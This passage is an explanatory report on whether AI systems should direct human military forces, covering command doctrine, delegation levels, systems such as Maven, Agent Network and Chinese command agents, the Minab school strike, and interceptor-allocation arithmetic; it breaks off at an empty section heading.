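# AI commanders and human forces: whether to trust an AI with strategic decisions in war

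## What would it mean for an AI to command human forces?

An AI commander is an AI system whose outputs direct what human units do, whether or not it formally holds authority over them. Its decisions might range from which incoming missile an air-defence crew should shoot at to which aims a country should fight for. The US Department of Defense was interested in automating parts of command by the 1960s, according to an article in E-International Relations (2022). Its Strategic Computing Initiative, a research programme that began in the 1980s, aimed to build systems that could process combat data and help commanders understand a battle. Software of this sort is a decision support system, which offers assessments or options that a person may accept or reject. How well the person can exercise that choice depends on how much time they have and what other information they can see.

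### Command and control

The military term "command and control" covers two different things. Command is the authority to set aims and give orders, and control is directing and adjusting how they are carried out. *AJP-01*, NATO's top-level doctrine manual, defines command as authority vested in "a member of the armed forces", which on its face rules software out. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) goes further and describes command as an "intrinsically deliberate, human activity" that carries personal responsibility and accountability. Control also formally belongs to the commander, but a staff often does the work of checking that an operation is on course and correcting it in time if it isn't. Software can take over that kind of work piece by piece.

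So under NATO's definitions, an AI cannot command anyone. But those definitions only cover who holds authority, and units may still carry out an AI's choices. If a general signs whatever the software proposes, the general has command in NATO's sense, and the software is an AI commander in the sense above.

Under mission command, NATO's preferred style of command, a superior gives subordinates the aim and its purpose (the commander's intent) and leaves the method to them. According to NATO, a mission in this style has five parts: who, what, when, where and why. An AI could fill either role, working out the method for a human superior or giving human subordinates their aim and its purpose.

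### A city under missile attack

Suppose several countries have each sent one or more batteries to defend the same city. A battery is a unit with its own launchers, crew and usually radar. Many missiles and drones arrive at once, some of them decoys. Each battery sees part of the sky and has a limited stock of interceptors, the missiles it fires at incoming weapons. Two batteries that fire at the same target may waste an interceptor, and a target that each leaves to the other gets through. A person or a machine has to divide the targets among the batteries within minutes and prevent fratricide, the killing of one's own or allied forces by mistake.

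Raids on this scale happen. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles at Ukrainian cities in October 2025 alone.

The crews around the city are "allied human forces" in two senses. If an AI coordinates the defence, they are people fighting alongside it. They also belong to several allied countries, which limits the authority of any coordinator, human or AI. According to NATO, full command exists only within a country's own services. An allied commander may instead receive operational command, which includes the power to assign missions and reassign units, or the narrower operational control, which covers specific missions usually limited by function, time or place. Governments also add caveats, which are national restrictions on what their troops may do. Some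 member states, for example, do not allow deadly force to protect property. In NATO's system, no commander can delegate more authority than he or she received.

An AI that coordinated the batteries for a NATO commander would therefore have only the commander's authority, which is incomplete. A crew might refuse an instruction because its own government forbids the act, without judging whether the instruction was a good one.

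### Three levels of war

Military writers sort decisions in war into three levels. Deciding which battery fires at which missile is tactical, because it concerns a single engagement. Deciding how many interceptors to fire tonight, when another raid will probably come next week, is operational, because it concerns a campaign of linked engagements. Deciding whether to strike the launch sites on enemy soil and risk a wider conflict is strategic, because it concerns the aims and overall direction of the war.

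*Levels of War*, an older US Army course text, loosely ties the levels to formation size, so that corps and smaller units are generally tactical. This is useful for organising headquarters but less useful for classifying decisions. LeFever (2020), in *Levels of Failure*, traces the operational level, a fairly late addition, to the 1982 edition of a US Army field manual. He argues that the three-level model has since been extended to the link between tactics and national policy, which it describes badly.

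The missile raid gives some support to this complaint. A rule that always sends interceptors to protect the military airfield before the apartment blocks decides whom the defence is for, even though it looks like a tactical setting. An AI that works only at the tactical level can therefore carry out a strategic choice, and the people who set it up may not have noticed that they made one.

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025), a paper on AI in decisions to go to war, instead distinguishes deciding on a mission from planning or executing it. Deciding on a mission is harder to practise, rehearse and test. This distinction matters more than the level of war for deciding how much to hand over to an AI.

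### A ladder of roles

An AI can take part in command in at least five ways, each leaving a person less to decide than the one before. In the table, a course of action is one of the plans a staff gives a commander to choose from.

| What the AI does | In the missile raid | What a person still decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informs | Identifies each incoming object and estimates where it will land | What to do about it |
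| Proposes plans | Offers several courses of action for sharing the targets among the batteries | Which plan to adopt, if any |
| Assigns tasks within a human's plan | Tells each battery which target to engage, following priorities that a commander fixed | The plan, the priorities and the rules for opening fire |
| Gives orders under human intent | Receives an aim such as "keep the hospitals and the power supply working", then makes the plan, moves batteries and holds back reserves | The aim and the limits |
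| Sets aims | Chooses what to protect and what to give up | Only whether to go on following the system |

When an AI only provides information or proposes plans, a person must choose a plan before any orders reach the crews. Once it assigns tasks, the crews get their instructions from the software, and the people in charge have made most of their decisions beforehand. They may still have a veto, but rejecting a plan is a different job from making one.

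Müller and colleagues describe the software on the lower part of the ladder by the human job it does. Spotting enemy vehicles in an image is a junior worker's task, finding patterns in enemy movements is a trained analyst's, and laying out likely scenarios with recommended courses of action is a senior analyst's. At the top of the ladder, there is little support for letting an AI set aims. Even the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke, who expect machines to take over much of command, presume in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023) that a country's civilian leaders would set an AI general's war objectives.

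The same AI system can have different degrees of authority at different levels of war. It might give orders freely within a single engagement but only provide information when the government discusses a ceasefire.

### How advice turns into orders

The right-hand column of the table shows who formally decides. The article in E-International Relations argues that this is the wrong place to look, because a decision is the output of a process, not a single moment of choice. It compares this to cooking, where replacing the nutmeg in a recipe with chilli powder changes the meal, even if the diner freely chooses to eat it.

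US Army and Marine Corps planners identify "decision points" in advance, moments when they expect the commander to make a key choice. They usually list the available courses of action and the conditions that would call for each, and the staff watches for those conditions during the operation. If software does the watching, its assessment of events determines which choice the commander faces and when. In the missile raid, the plan might be to ignore decoys, and the software might mislabel a real missile as a decoy. The missile would then get through without anyone having decided to let it through. The AI would only be providing information, but it would have more effect on the outcome than an AI that assigns targets from a list an officer had time to check.

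Sparrow and Henschke argue that an AI's advice to soldiers will eventually have the "psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders". People tend to trust a machine too much once it has proved generally reliable. The AI may also draw on many sensors when the soldier has only his or her own view, so overruling it can be wrong. And once the AI performs well enough, a soldier who insists on his or her own judgement puts comrades at risk.

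An officer in one of the batteries has reasons to follow the recommendation on her screen, even though nobody has ordered her to. She has only seconds to decide, and her radar covers one part of the sky, while the recommendation draws on data from all of it. If she overrules it and is wrong, she will have to explain why, whereas she will have followed procedure if she accepts a wrong recommendation.

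This is a forecast that Sparrow and Henschke draw from general research on how people use computers. It holds only if the system performs well enough for deference to make sense and the officer has no independent way to check it. If she has another radar picture and a minute to compare the two, she can still treat the system's output as advice. Missile defence is close to the worst case because she doesn't have that minute. Staff at a headquarters planning next month's campaign have more time to check, but they may still lack grounds to object if none of them can tell how the software reached its answer.

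### Loops, centaurs and minotaurs

The usual terms for human control come from weapons policy. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene. With a human off (or "out of") the loop, a person has no part in the action once the system is running. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons: semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected; supervised weapons, which an operator can monitor and halt; and fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets on their own once activated.

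Writers routinely conflate these categories, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, which asks for tighter definitions within the existing scheme. A presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, and CSIS wants a bigger change. It argues that the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that assigns targets and directs a force, because the decision to strike is made there. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, counts three different policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners. The American one asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which, as the Congressional Research Service explains, does not mean manual control of the weapon.

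The loop terms have a larger gap when applied to an AI commander, because they describe single actions and don't cover who made the plan. An officer can be in the loop, approving every launch, under a plan that software wrote and she never saw. In another battery, the interceptors may fire automatically, with nobody in the loop, under priorities that a human commander spent a week arguing over. It is far from obvious that the first arrangement involves more human command.

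Another pair of terms distinguishes human-machine teams by who is in charge. In a centaur team, named after the mythical creature with a human head on a horse's body, people are in charge. Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, coined the term "centaur warfighting" for this arrangement. In a minotaur team, named after the creature with a bull's head on a human body, people work under the control, supervision or command of an AI. Sparrow and Henschke introduced the contrast, and argue that minotaur teams will win and that using them raises serious ethical problems.

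Their civilian example is the Amazon warehouse. Amazon uses an algorithm to assign storage locations that cut collection time, and handheld devices show workers what to fetch and where to find it. Because no item has a fixed place, workers could not find the goods without the machine, so they can ignore its instructions only by stopping work.

The same equipment can be labelled a centaur or a minotaur. The US counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system is a radar-guided, computer-controlled gun that could engage targets unsupervised, but current doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement to lower the risk of friendly fire. Scharre presents it as a model centaur. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that it is a minotaur, because the operator is unlikely to contradict the machine. The label also depends on who is counted as part of the team. A squad under an AI squad leader is a minotaur,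 but the larger unit looks like a centaur if it includes the human officer who commands that AI, though this may not reassure the soldiers in the squad.

### Trust, trustworthiness and obedience

Trust is willingness to rely on something despite the risk of loss. A battery crew trusts the AI if they hold fire on a missile heading toward them because the AI has assigned it to another battery, even though they may die if the AI is wrong.

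A system is trustworthy if it does the job well enough to deserve the crew's reliance. A crew can trust a bad system or distrust a good one, and the crew's confidence does not change which missiles the software misses.

Obedience is also different from trust. A crew may follow an AI's instructions out of discipline or fear of punishment while believing the instructions are foolish, and a crew that trusts the AI completely may still disobey because of a national caveat. Counting how often crews comply therefore gives little information about trust. An observer would learn more by checking whether they quietly hold back a few interceptors in case the AI is wrong.

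NATO treats trust as a prerequisite of human command, too, at every level. The more a superior and a subordinate trust each other, the more freely the subordinate may choose a method. Trust grows out of shared experience, demonstrated skill and some tolerance of mistakes on both sides, and NATO warns that it is harder to build in multinational forces and in forces put together at short notice. An AI can demonstrate skill, but it is less clear what would count as shared experience with one.

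Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is at the task in hand. A system might be excellent against slow drones and poor against ballistic missiles, and a crew whose trust matched its average performance would rely on it too little against the drones and too much against the missiles. Following a machine's advice when it is wrong is called automation bias, and rejecting it when it is right is called algorithm aversion. Neither error is visible to the person making it, since an officer who overrules a good recommendation may be looking at the same screen, with the same reasons for doubt, as one who overrules a bad one.

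## How much do armed forces already delegate to AI?

Most of the AI that armed forces are known to use in command informs people or proposes plans to them, the two lowest rungs of the ladder. The best-documented example is Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for finding targets and planning strikes. The data company Palantir builds it. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that it now has about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Some NATO allies also use it.

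### From sensor to strike in Maven

CSIS pieced together how Maven works from public demonstrations, interviews and Palantir's unpublished documents. A strike on a newly found target goes through five steps:

1. Drones, satellites, radars, intercepted signals and written reports feed data into a single map. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target. Human analysts are responsible for checking the labels.
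3. A user selects one of these detections as a target. The same map shows friendly forces and civilian populations nearby.
4. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could make the strike. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the sensors.

A person decides whether to believe the label, whether to strike, and what to strike with, but the software has already narrowed each choice. An analyst who reviews yellow boxes will probably miss a vehicle that the model failed to box, and an officer in a hurry has little reason to read to the bottom of a ranked list.

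Maven also writes courses of action, which puts it on the second rung. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described this in a March 2026 talk, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In the war with Iran, Maven identified the friendly unit best placed to hit a given target and generated plans covering the direction of attack and the munitions.

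Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later. Analysts can use them to ask questions about the data in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. No public data supports either figure. Until now the models have come from Anthropic, which fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 over limits on their use.

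The evidence for savings in staff is better. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven in the US 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 people. Exercises are easier than war, so the ratio may not hold in combat. If it comes close, there would be about one person to notice mistakes for every hundred in the earlier cell.

Maven can also go further than the second rung. Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes in May 2026 that once a person has approved a target, parts of the software can run automatically and connect the sensor to the weapon. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, adds that in trials a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on with a phone or tablet. In that set-up the person still decides what to hit but no longer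 has to work out how, which is close to the third rung, where software assigns tasks within a human's plan.

The Pentagon expects to rely on Maven for a long time. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the defence budget. He also called for "AI-enabled decisionmaking" to be the cornerstone of US plans for connecting sensors and commanders across the services. The U.S. Army reports in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* that it plans to teach Maven to mid-career officers at its staff college. Those officers will learn to plan with the software before they have any experience of leading a large staff on their own.

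### Agent Network and GenAI.mil

In June 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, launched Agent Network. Agents are AI programs that carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf. According to the department's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The project builds on Palantir's work for Maven, and its partners include the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

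So officially it is also on the second rung. But while a user starts the Maven sequence above by picking out a detection, here the agents also take over the monitoring, and with it the staff's influence over which choices reach the commander.

Agent Network also covers larger decisions than single strikes. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai note that the US military's AI strategy of January 2026 assigned it to campaign planning, battle management and decision support. Campaign planning belongs to the operational level of war. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Neither the release nor MeriTalk's article gives test results. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) notes continuing concerns about the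 power of such agents and how to govern them.

GenAI.mil, a more ordinary product, gives people across the department access to commercial chatbots. It began with Google's Gemini, and versions of ChatGPT and Grok had been added by September, according to a notice from the Air Force Personnel Center (2026). *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the platform reached 1.5 million users in six months. Part of this growth is due to a Pentagon mandate to use it, which *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes. Staff use it for document-heavy planning and logistics work, according to an article in War on the Rocks. This is mostly first-rung work, though a chatbot that drafts a plan for an officer to edit is on the second rung.

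Army Cyber Command, which defends and attacks computer networks, is building a team of AI agents to match the roles in a human cyber-protection team. For each task, its staff decide whether the agent can work alone or a person should check its work, and they give the agent more freedom as it performs well. In October 2026 its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that a human was still in the loop for all of the work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*.

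### AI in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the system existed. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. Planners had selected many fixed targets long before the war, so the average doesn't measure how long anyone had to consider each one, but somebody still had to recheck a very long list in a short time.

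Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed on 11 March that US forces were using a variety of AI tools to sift through data. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, he added that people always made the final decision on whether to engage a target. The National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use* reports that an Air Force general told Congress that AI tools had quickly lowered the classification of secret intelligence so that drone operators in the field could see it. Deciding who may see intelligence is usually slow staff work, but in this case software did part of it during combat.

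### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, according to an Associated Press reconstruction (2026). *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times in October 2026, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults. As of early July, the US government had not directly accepted blame or formally released its findings, and the investigation's report was still unpublished in mid-October.

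There is wide agreement that old intelligence was one cause. A US inquiry had reached that preliminary conclusion by 11 March, according to press reports cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The site had been a Revolutionary Guard compound, and newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance for the school. The military also missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder's account of a Los Angeles Times investigation into faults in the target databases. An official told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

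The role of AI in the Iran school strike is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame the analysts who built the target lists. They expect that the compound was a "deliberate" target, which people select in advance and military lawyers review. The US military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on a list. Albergotti adds that software might have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search could have turned up the school.

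Seven months later, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found three contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI. This is stronger evidence because it describes the investigation's findings, while Albergotti's sources were partly reasoning from how the US normally picks targets. But it is still a press account of an unpublished report, and "over-reliance on AI" could mean, for example, that software moved the compound up the list or that reviewers skipped a check because they assumed the software had done it.

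Both accounts could be true. People could have put the compound on the list years ago, and AI could have helped rush the list into action. No public evidence shows that an AI chose the school as a target. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for the sake of "expediency". If they are right, the Pentagon relied too little on software that would have slowed the work down, as well as too much on software that sped it up.

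### China's caged commander and its digital chief of staff

The Chinese military's newspaper has promised for years that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that this promise will be kept. The principle is political as well as military, because under the rule that "the Party commands the gun", only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission may mobilise the armed forces. An AI with real command authority would be hard to fit into that arrangement.

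The most complete AI commander that any country has described publicly is nevertheless Chinese. In 2024 a team at the Joint Operations College of the National Defence University, led by the engineer Jia Chenxing, published a paper on a "virtual commander" that imitates a human commander's experience, habits of thought and personality, including the flaws. Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that the team gave it supreme authority in large computer wargames involving every branch of the Chinese military, but confined it to the laboratory. Within the games it is on at least the fourth rung. Its forces are also simulated, so the experiment does not show whether human units would carry out its orders.

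The same college uses more modest software for teaching. In a command exercise there in June 2026, students facing a surprise attack by an opposing team used a decision support system and a database of tactics to get quickly from reconnaissance to a decision, according to state media (People's Daily Online, *传承抗大精神，锻造智能化尖兵*, 2026).

Researchers at China's National University of Defence Technology have built an agent that works as a digital chief of staff for a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. The agent combines a language model with live battlefield data, and its main job is to identify the information the commander most needs but doesn't yet have. The South China Morning Post reported on it in 2026, and the Romanian broadcaster Digi24 summarises that report in *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*.

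The researchers tested it in a simulated beach landing against five military experts with an average of 12 years' service. When an enemy armoured battalion began to move, the agent compared the movement with military doctrine and flagged that nobody knew where the enemy's reserves were, which could mean an ambush. Digi24 reports that it then recommended sending reconnaissance units, but *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate* (2026), in the Peruvian newspaper La República, says it assigned them. Recommending the units would put it on the second rung, and assigning them would put it on the third. The second is more likely, because a chief of staff normally advises and Digi24 describes the software as aiding a command team.

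The test results are also easy to misread. Digi24 reports that decisions came 43% faster, but describes this both as the AI's advantage over human commanders and as a command team's improvement on its own earlier speed. The agent also recalled key data with more than 90% accuracy when jamming disrupted communications. That recall is useful, but neither figure shows that the landing went better.

The developers acknowledge a "cold start" problem, in which the agent has little information to work from if a commander is new or has no record of past decisions. They trained it for beach landings and have not fully tested it in cities or mountains, according to *Çin, Tayvan simülasyonunda yapay zeka komutanını sınadı*, on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. La República describes the agent as already running on command platforms, but Digi24 is more cautious about whether battalions have it.

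According to War on the Rocks, China's procurement documents present decision-support AI partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in the country's officers. Officers may find it hard to overrule software that their superiors bought because they doubted officers' judgement.

### Ukraine's Delta and the US Golden Dome

Ukraine's main battle-management system, Delta, puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers on a shared digital map. Its AI tools search drone video for Russian vehicles, and Ukraine's defence ministry has said they find about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week. Commanders use the map to decide what to attack and with which unit. Delta does roughly what the first three steps of Maven do, for a whole army, and its AI is mainly on the first rung.

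Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States, could need much more delegation. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 calls for a defence that includes interceptors in space, some of which would hit missiles soon after launch. A long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so software would almost certainly have to match interceptors to targets. The order does not give AI a role in deciding when to fire, and it leaves open whether a person would approve each shot. The Missile Defense Agency's large SHIELD contract, which can fund work on the shield, mentions AI and machine learning only in general terms.

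### The highest rung so far

Outside wargames, no armed force is known to have gone past the third rung, or to have reached it above the tactical level. Air-defence systems have long been able to match weapons to incoming missiles under rules that people set beforehand. The Chinese manufacturer Norinco sells a newer system that covers more of the battle. Its Intelligent Precision Strike System dispatches drones, tracks targets, draws up strike plans and sends out firing information. Chinese forces tried it in an exercise, and almost everything except the command to fire was autonomous, according to a company video described in Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle*. A sales video is weak evidence of how well the system works, but it shows what the company thinks its customers want.

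Above the tactical level, the known systems go no further than the second rung, and the most ambitious case is Agent Network's work on campaign planning. Secret programmes may have gone further. Formal approval may also mean less than it appears to, as witnesses warned the US Congress in a September 2026 hearing (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). But no armed force is known to have given an AI a general aim and let it command human units in the field.

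## Why might an AI coordinate a defence better than people?

Letting an AI command human units is easiest to justify when a city is under missile attack, because everyone agrees on the aim and much of the work is arithmetic that must be done within minutes.

### Twelve missiles and twelve batteries

Suppose twelve missiles are heading for a city with twelve batteries around it. Each battery has one interceptor, which destroys its target 80% of the time. All the batteries fire at once, so no crew can wait to see what the others hit.

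If each battery picks a target at random, the chance that a particular battery destroys a particular missile is 0.8/12, or about 6.7%. The missile has a 93.3% chance of surviving that battery and a 43.7% chance of surviving all twelve. The average number that get through is therefore:

12 × (1 − 0.8/12)^12 ≈ 5.2

If a coordinator gives each battery a different target, every missile faces one interceptor and has a 20% chance of surviving it:

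12 × 0.2 = 2.4

The coordinator improves the defence by assigning interceptors to missiles that nobody would otherwise have shot at, using the same number and quality of interceptors. If each battery chose its target at random, the chance that all twelve would pass over a given missile is (11/12)^12, or about 35%. On average, 4.2 missiles would therefore fly in unopposed, while others would be targeted by two or three interceptors each. The city would need about 24 uncoordinated interceptors to do as well as it does with 12 coordinated ones.

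Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proves that spreading interceptors as evenly as possible is the best strategy when all the missiles and interceptors are alike and the defenders fire a single salvo. The advantage over choosing targets at random tends to be larger when interceptors are more likely to hit. If they hit only 40% of the time, coordination would reduce the number of missiles getting through only from 8.0 to 7.2.

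The crews could coordinate without an AI by dividing the city into twelve sectors beforehand, with each battery shooting only at missiles aimed at its own sector. If exactly one missile came at each sector, 2.4 would get through, as with a coordinator. But an attacker has no reason to spread the missiles evenly. The table shows the average result if the missiles fall on the sectors at random.

| How the batteries choose | Missiles nobody shoots at | Missiles that survive a shot | Total that get through |
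| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each picks at random | 4.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| Fixed sectors, uneven raid | 4.2 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| A coordinator assigns one each | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Assigning batteries to sectors works slightly worse than random choice here because a battery in a quiet sector can't help its neighbour. But it leaves about four interceptors unfired, which the city may need the following night. The coordinator's figure is for the case where every crew obeys.

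### What ordinary software can do

Moskowitz, Gassler and Paulhamus (2002), in *A Comparison of Tactical Ballistic Missile Defense Engagement Coordination Schemes*, tested a more realistic version at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. In their simulation, 20 ballistic missiles came down within ten seconds of each other against four ships. Each ship could usually handle five missiles at once, so the defence had just enough capacity and none to waste. They compared four methods, first with perfect radar and communications:

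- **Free fire.** Each ship shot at whatever it could reach. Four or five missiles almost always went unopposed.
- **Fixed sectors.** Each ship protected its own list of sites. Usually six missiles went unopposed, because one ship faced nine missiles and another faced none.
- **First launch.** A ship sent a message when it fired, and the others dropped that target. This worked much better, though two ships could still fire at the same missile if they launched almost together.
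- **Shared algorithm.** The ships exchanged lists of possible shots before anyone fired. This was nearly perfect.

The shared algorithm had no central commander. Every ship ran the same program on the same data, so they all divided the targets the same way. The program eliminated possible shots in a fixed order, starting with those that left too little time to coordinate, then those from ships that were already at capacity or short of interceptors. Later steps favoured ships with a lighter load and more interceptors left, and the last step broke ties by the ship's number. This fixed program, with no machine learning, captured most of the available gain more than twenty years ago, at least in a simulation.

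The results were worse with realistic equipment. Radars missed some missiles or detected them too late, and the ships often gave one object several track numbers and mistook it for several missiles. These duplicates caused 88% of the shared algorithm's double engagements. The algorithm still beat the first-launch method, but by a smaller margin. At least one missile got through in all but one of the 400 realistic runs.

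A more capable AI could first provide a better picture of the sky, since even a perfect allocation of targets is of little use if the list of targets is wrong. Systems such as Maven already combine data from many sensors, a task that Sparrow and Henschke think can be too much for people.

### When the missiles are not alike

A real raid is also a harder problem than the twelve-missile example. There are about 479 million ways to give twelve batteries one target each. These are all equally good if the missiles are identical, but some are much better than others if the missiles and batteries differ. Ordinary software can solve this quickly, but the problem gets harder if the defenders fire several rounds and each round changes what they should do next.

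*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) studies this version of the problem, in which a commander under severe time pressure must repeatedly divide a small firing capacity among different kinds of threats, with uncertain results. An extra interceptor is more useful against some targets than others. The commander might concentrate on a missile that is hard to hit, or spread the shots so that fewer missiles reach the city without being fired at. The better choice depends on what the defence is trying to achieve. A person can understand this trade-off and still be unable to work it out for forty incoming objects, and again half a minute later.

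### One picture of the sky

The defenders also have to avoid shooting each other. During Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, US forces shot down more than 80 drones and at least six ballistic missiles using ground, air and sea weapons, according to MITRE (2024), a US research organisation. British, French and Jordanian fighter jets reportedly shot down several more drones. When friendly aircraft share the sky with targets, an air defence crew that sees only its own radar may mistake an allied jet for a drone. An AI that combined data from every radar with the reported positions of friendly aircraft could tell the crew to hold fire.

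Sparrow and Henschke consider this one of the best moral reasons for handing some battlefield command to AI. US doctrine for the counter-rocket gun instead relies on a person's approval. A machine can correct a crew that sees too little of the sky. Human approval can correct for wrong data in the machine, but only if the person has time and another source of information.

A single picture also makes each mistake more serious. A friendly jet mislabelled in a shared picture becomes a target for every battery in range, whereas one crew's error leads to one bad shot if the batteries see the sky separately. Automated air defences have shot down friendly aircraft before. People can coordinate large coalitions too, given enough preparation. MITRE credits the 2024 defence to long-standing efforts to integrate the region's air defences, and notes that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates shared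 intelligence before the attack.

### The argument from tempo

One argument for machine command rests on speed alone. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, Adams (2001) argued that new technology was speeding up battle and leaving people less time to decide, so armed forces might have little alternative but to hand many decisions to machines. When one side automates, its opponent has less time to respond and more reason to automate as well.

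An AI might coordinate a defence better than people by deciding faster, even if its decisions are no better than theirs. If a missile will land in four minutes, a mediocre assignment of targets made in ten seconds is more useful than an excellent one made in five minutes.

Later writers have gone further. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, published by the US Marine Corps University, describes forecasts of a "hyperwar" in which people take almost no part in the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, argue that a human supervisor could not keep up with such a war. The supervisor would either approve whatever the machines proposed or slow them to human speed, which would defeat the purpose of using them.

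Hill and Blair also want advanced AI to shape decisions at the operational and strategic levels, where they do claim it will decide better than people. They expect it to find patterns in huge amounts of data that no person would notice, and to discover new strategies by playing against itself. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned this way and surpassed the best human play in chess, shogi and Go within hours. But those games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so its success is weak evidence of how well AI would run a military campaign.

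This area has a long record of premature forecasts. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, points out that analysts in the 1960s were predicting a much smaller role for human performance in combat, and thinks reports of human obsolescence have been exaggerated. In 2000 a US Senate committee wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen, but the United States missed both targets.

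The argument from speed also applies to fewer decisions than its supporters sometimes suggest. It is very strong for matching interceptors to missiles, where the enemy sets the deadline. But deciding whether to bomb the launch sites usually takes hours or days, and a government that rushes this decision often does so by choice.

### Machine heads and human hands

Sparrow and Henschke expect AI to take over much of the thinking in war while people still do much of the dangerous physical work. They argue that AI is already better at the mental tasks of war than robots are at the physical ones, and that AI is improving faster than robotics. Armed forces will therefore find it easier to replace the people who choose targets and set priorities than the people who carry, load and repair things. Machines will increasingly direct the people who remain.

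The computer scientist Donald Knuth observed that AI has mastered much of what requires thinking but little of what people and animals do without thinking. A child can walk across a muddy field and pick up an unfamiliar object, but both are hard for a robot. On land, people still have to move ammunition, build fortifications and clear buildings. At sea, they load weapons and service engines, but software could plausibly plan a ship's route, control its air defences and rank its targets.

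Sparrow and Henschke think that the success of drones has hidden this difference. A drone in open sky has few obstacles to avoid and nothing to pick up. They consider long-haul trucking a better guide. Logistics software increasingly directs what drivers collect and which route they take, while sensors send it data on the drivers' speed and performance.

A missile battery fits the pattern fairly well, because software can choose the target and the moment to fire, but people have to reload the launchers, repair the radar and move the battery before the enemy finds it. The Senate committee's missed goal for ground vehicles also supports the claim, since it was a forecast about robot bodies.

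The last step of the argument is the weakest, because even if software does most of the thinking, a person could still decide which of its proposals become orders to the crews. Sparrow and Henschke answer partly with the argument from tempo and partly with their prediction, covered earlier, that people will gradually come to treat good advice as orders. Both points apply better to a battery during a raid than to an officer deciding where the batteries should be next week.

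Better robots might replace human crews without returning command to people. Sparrow and Henschke warn that the software robots need to handle mud and rubble could also make AI better at strategy.

### The Nellis trial

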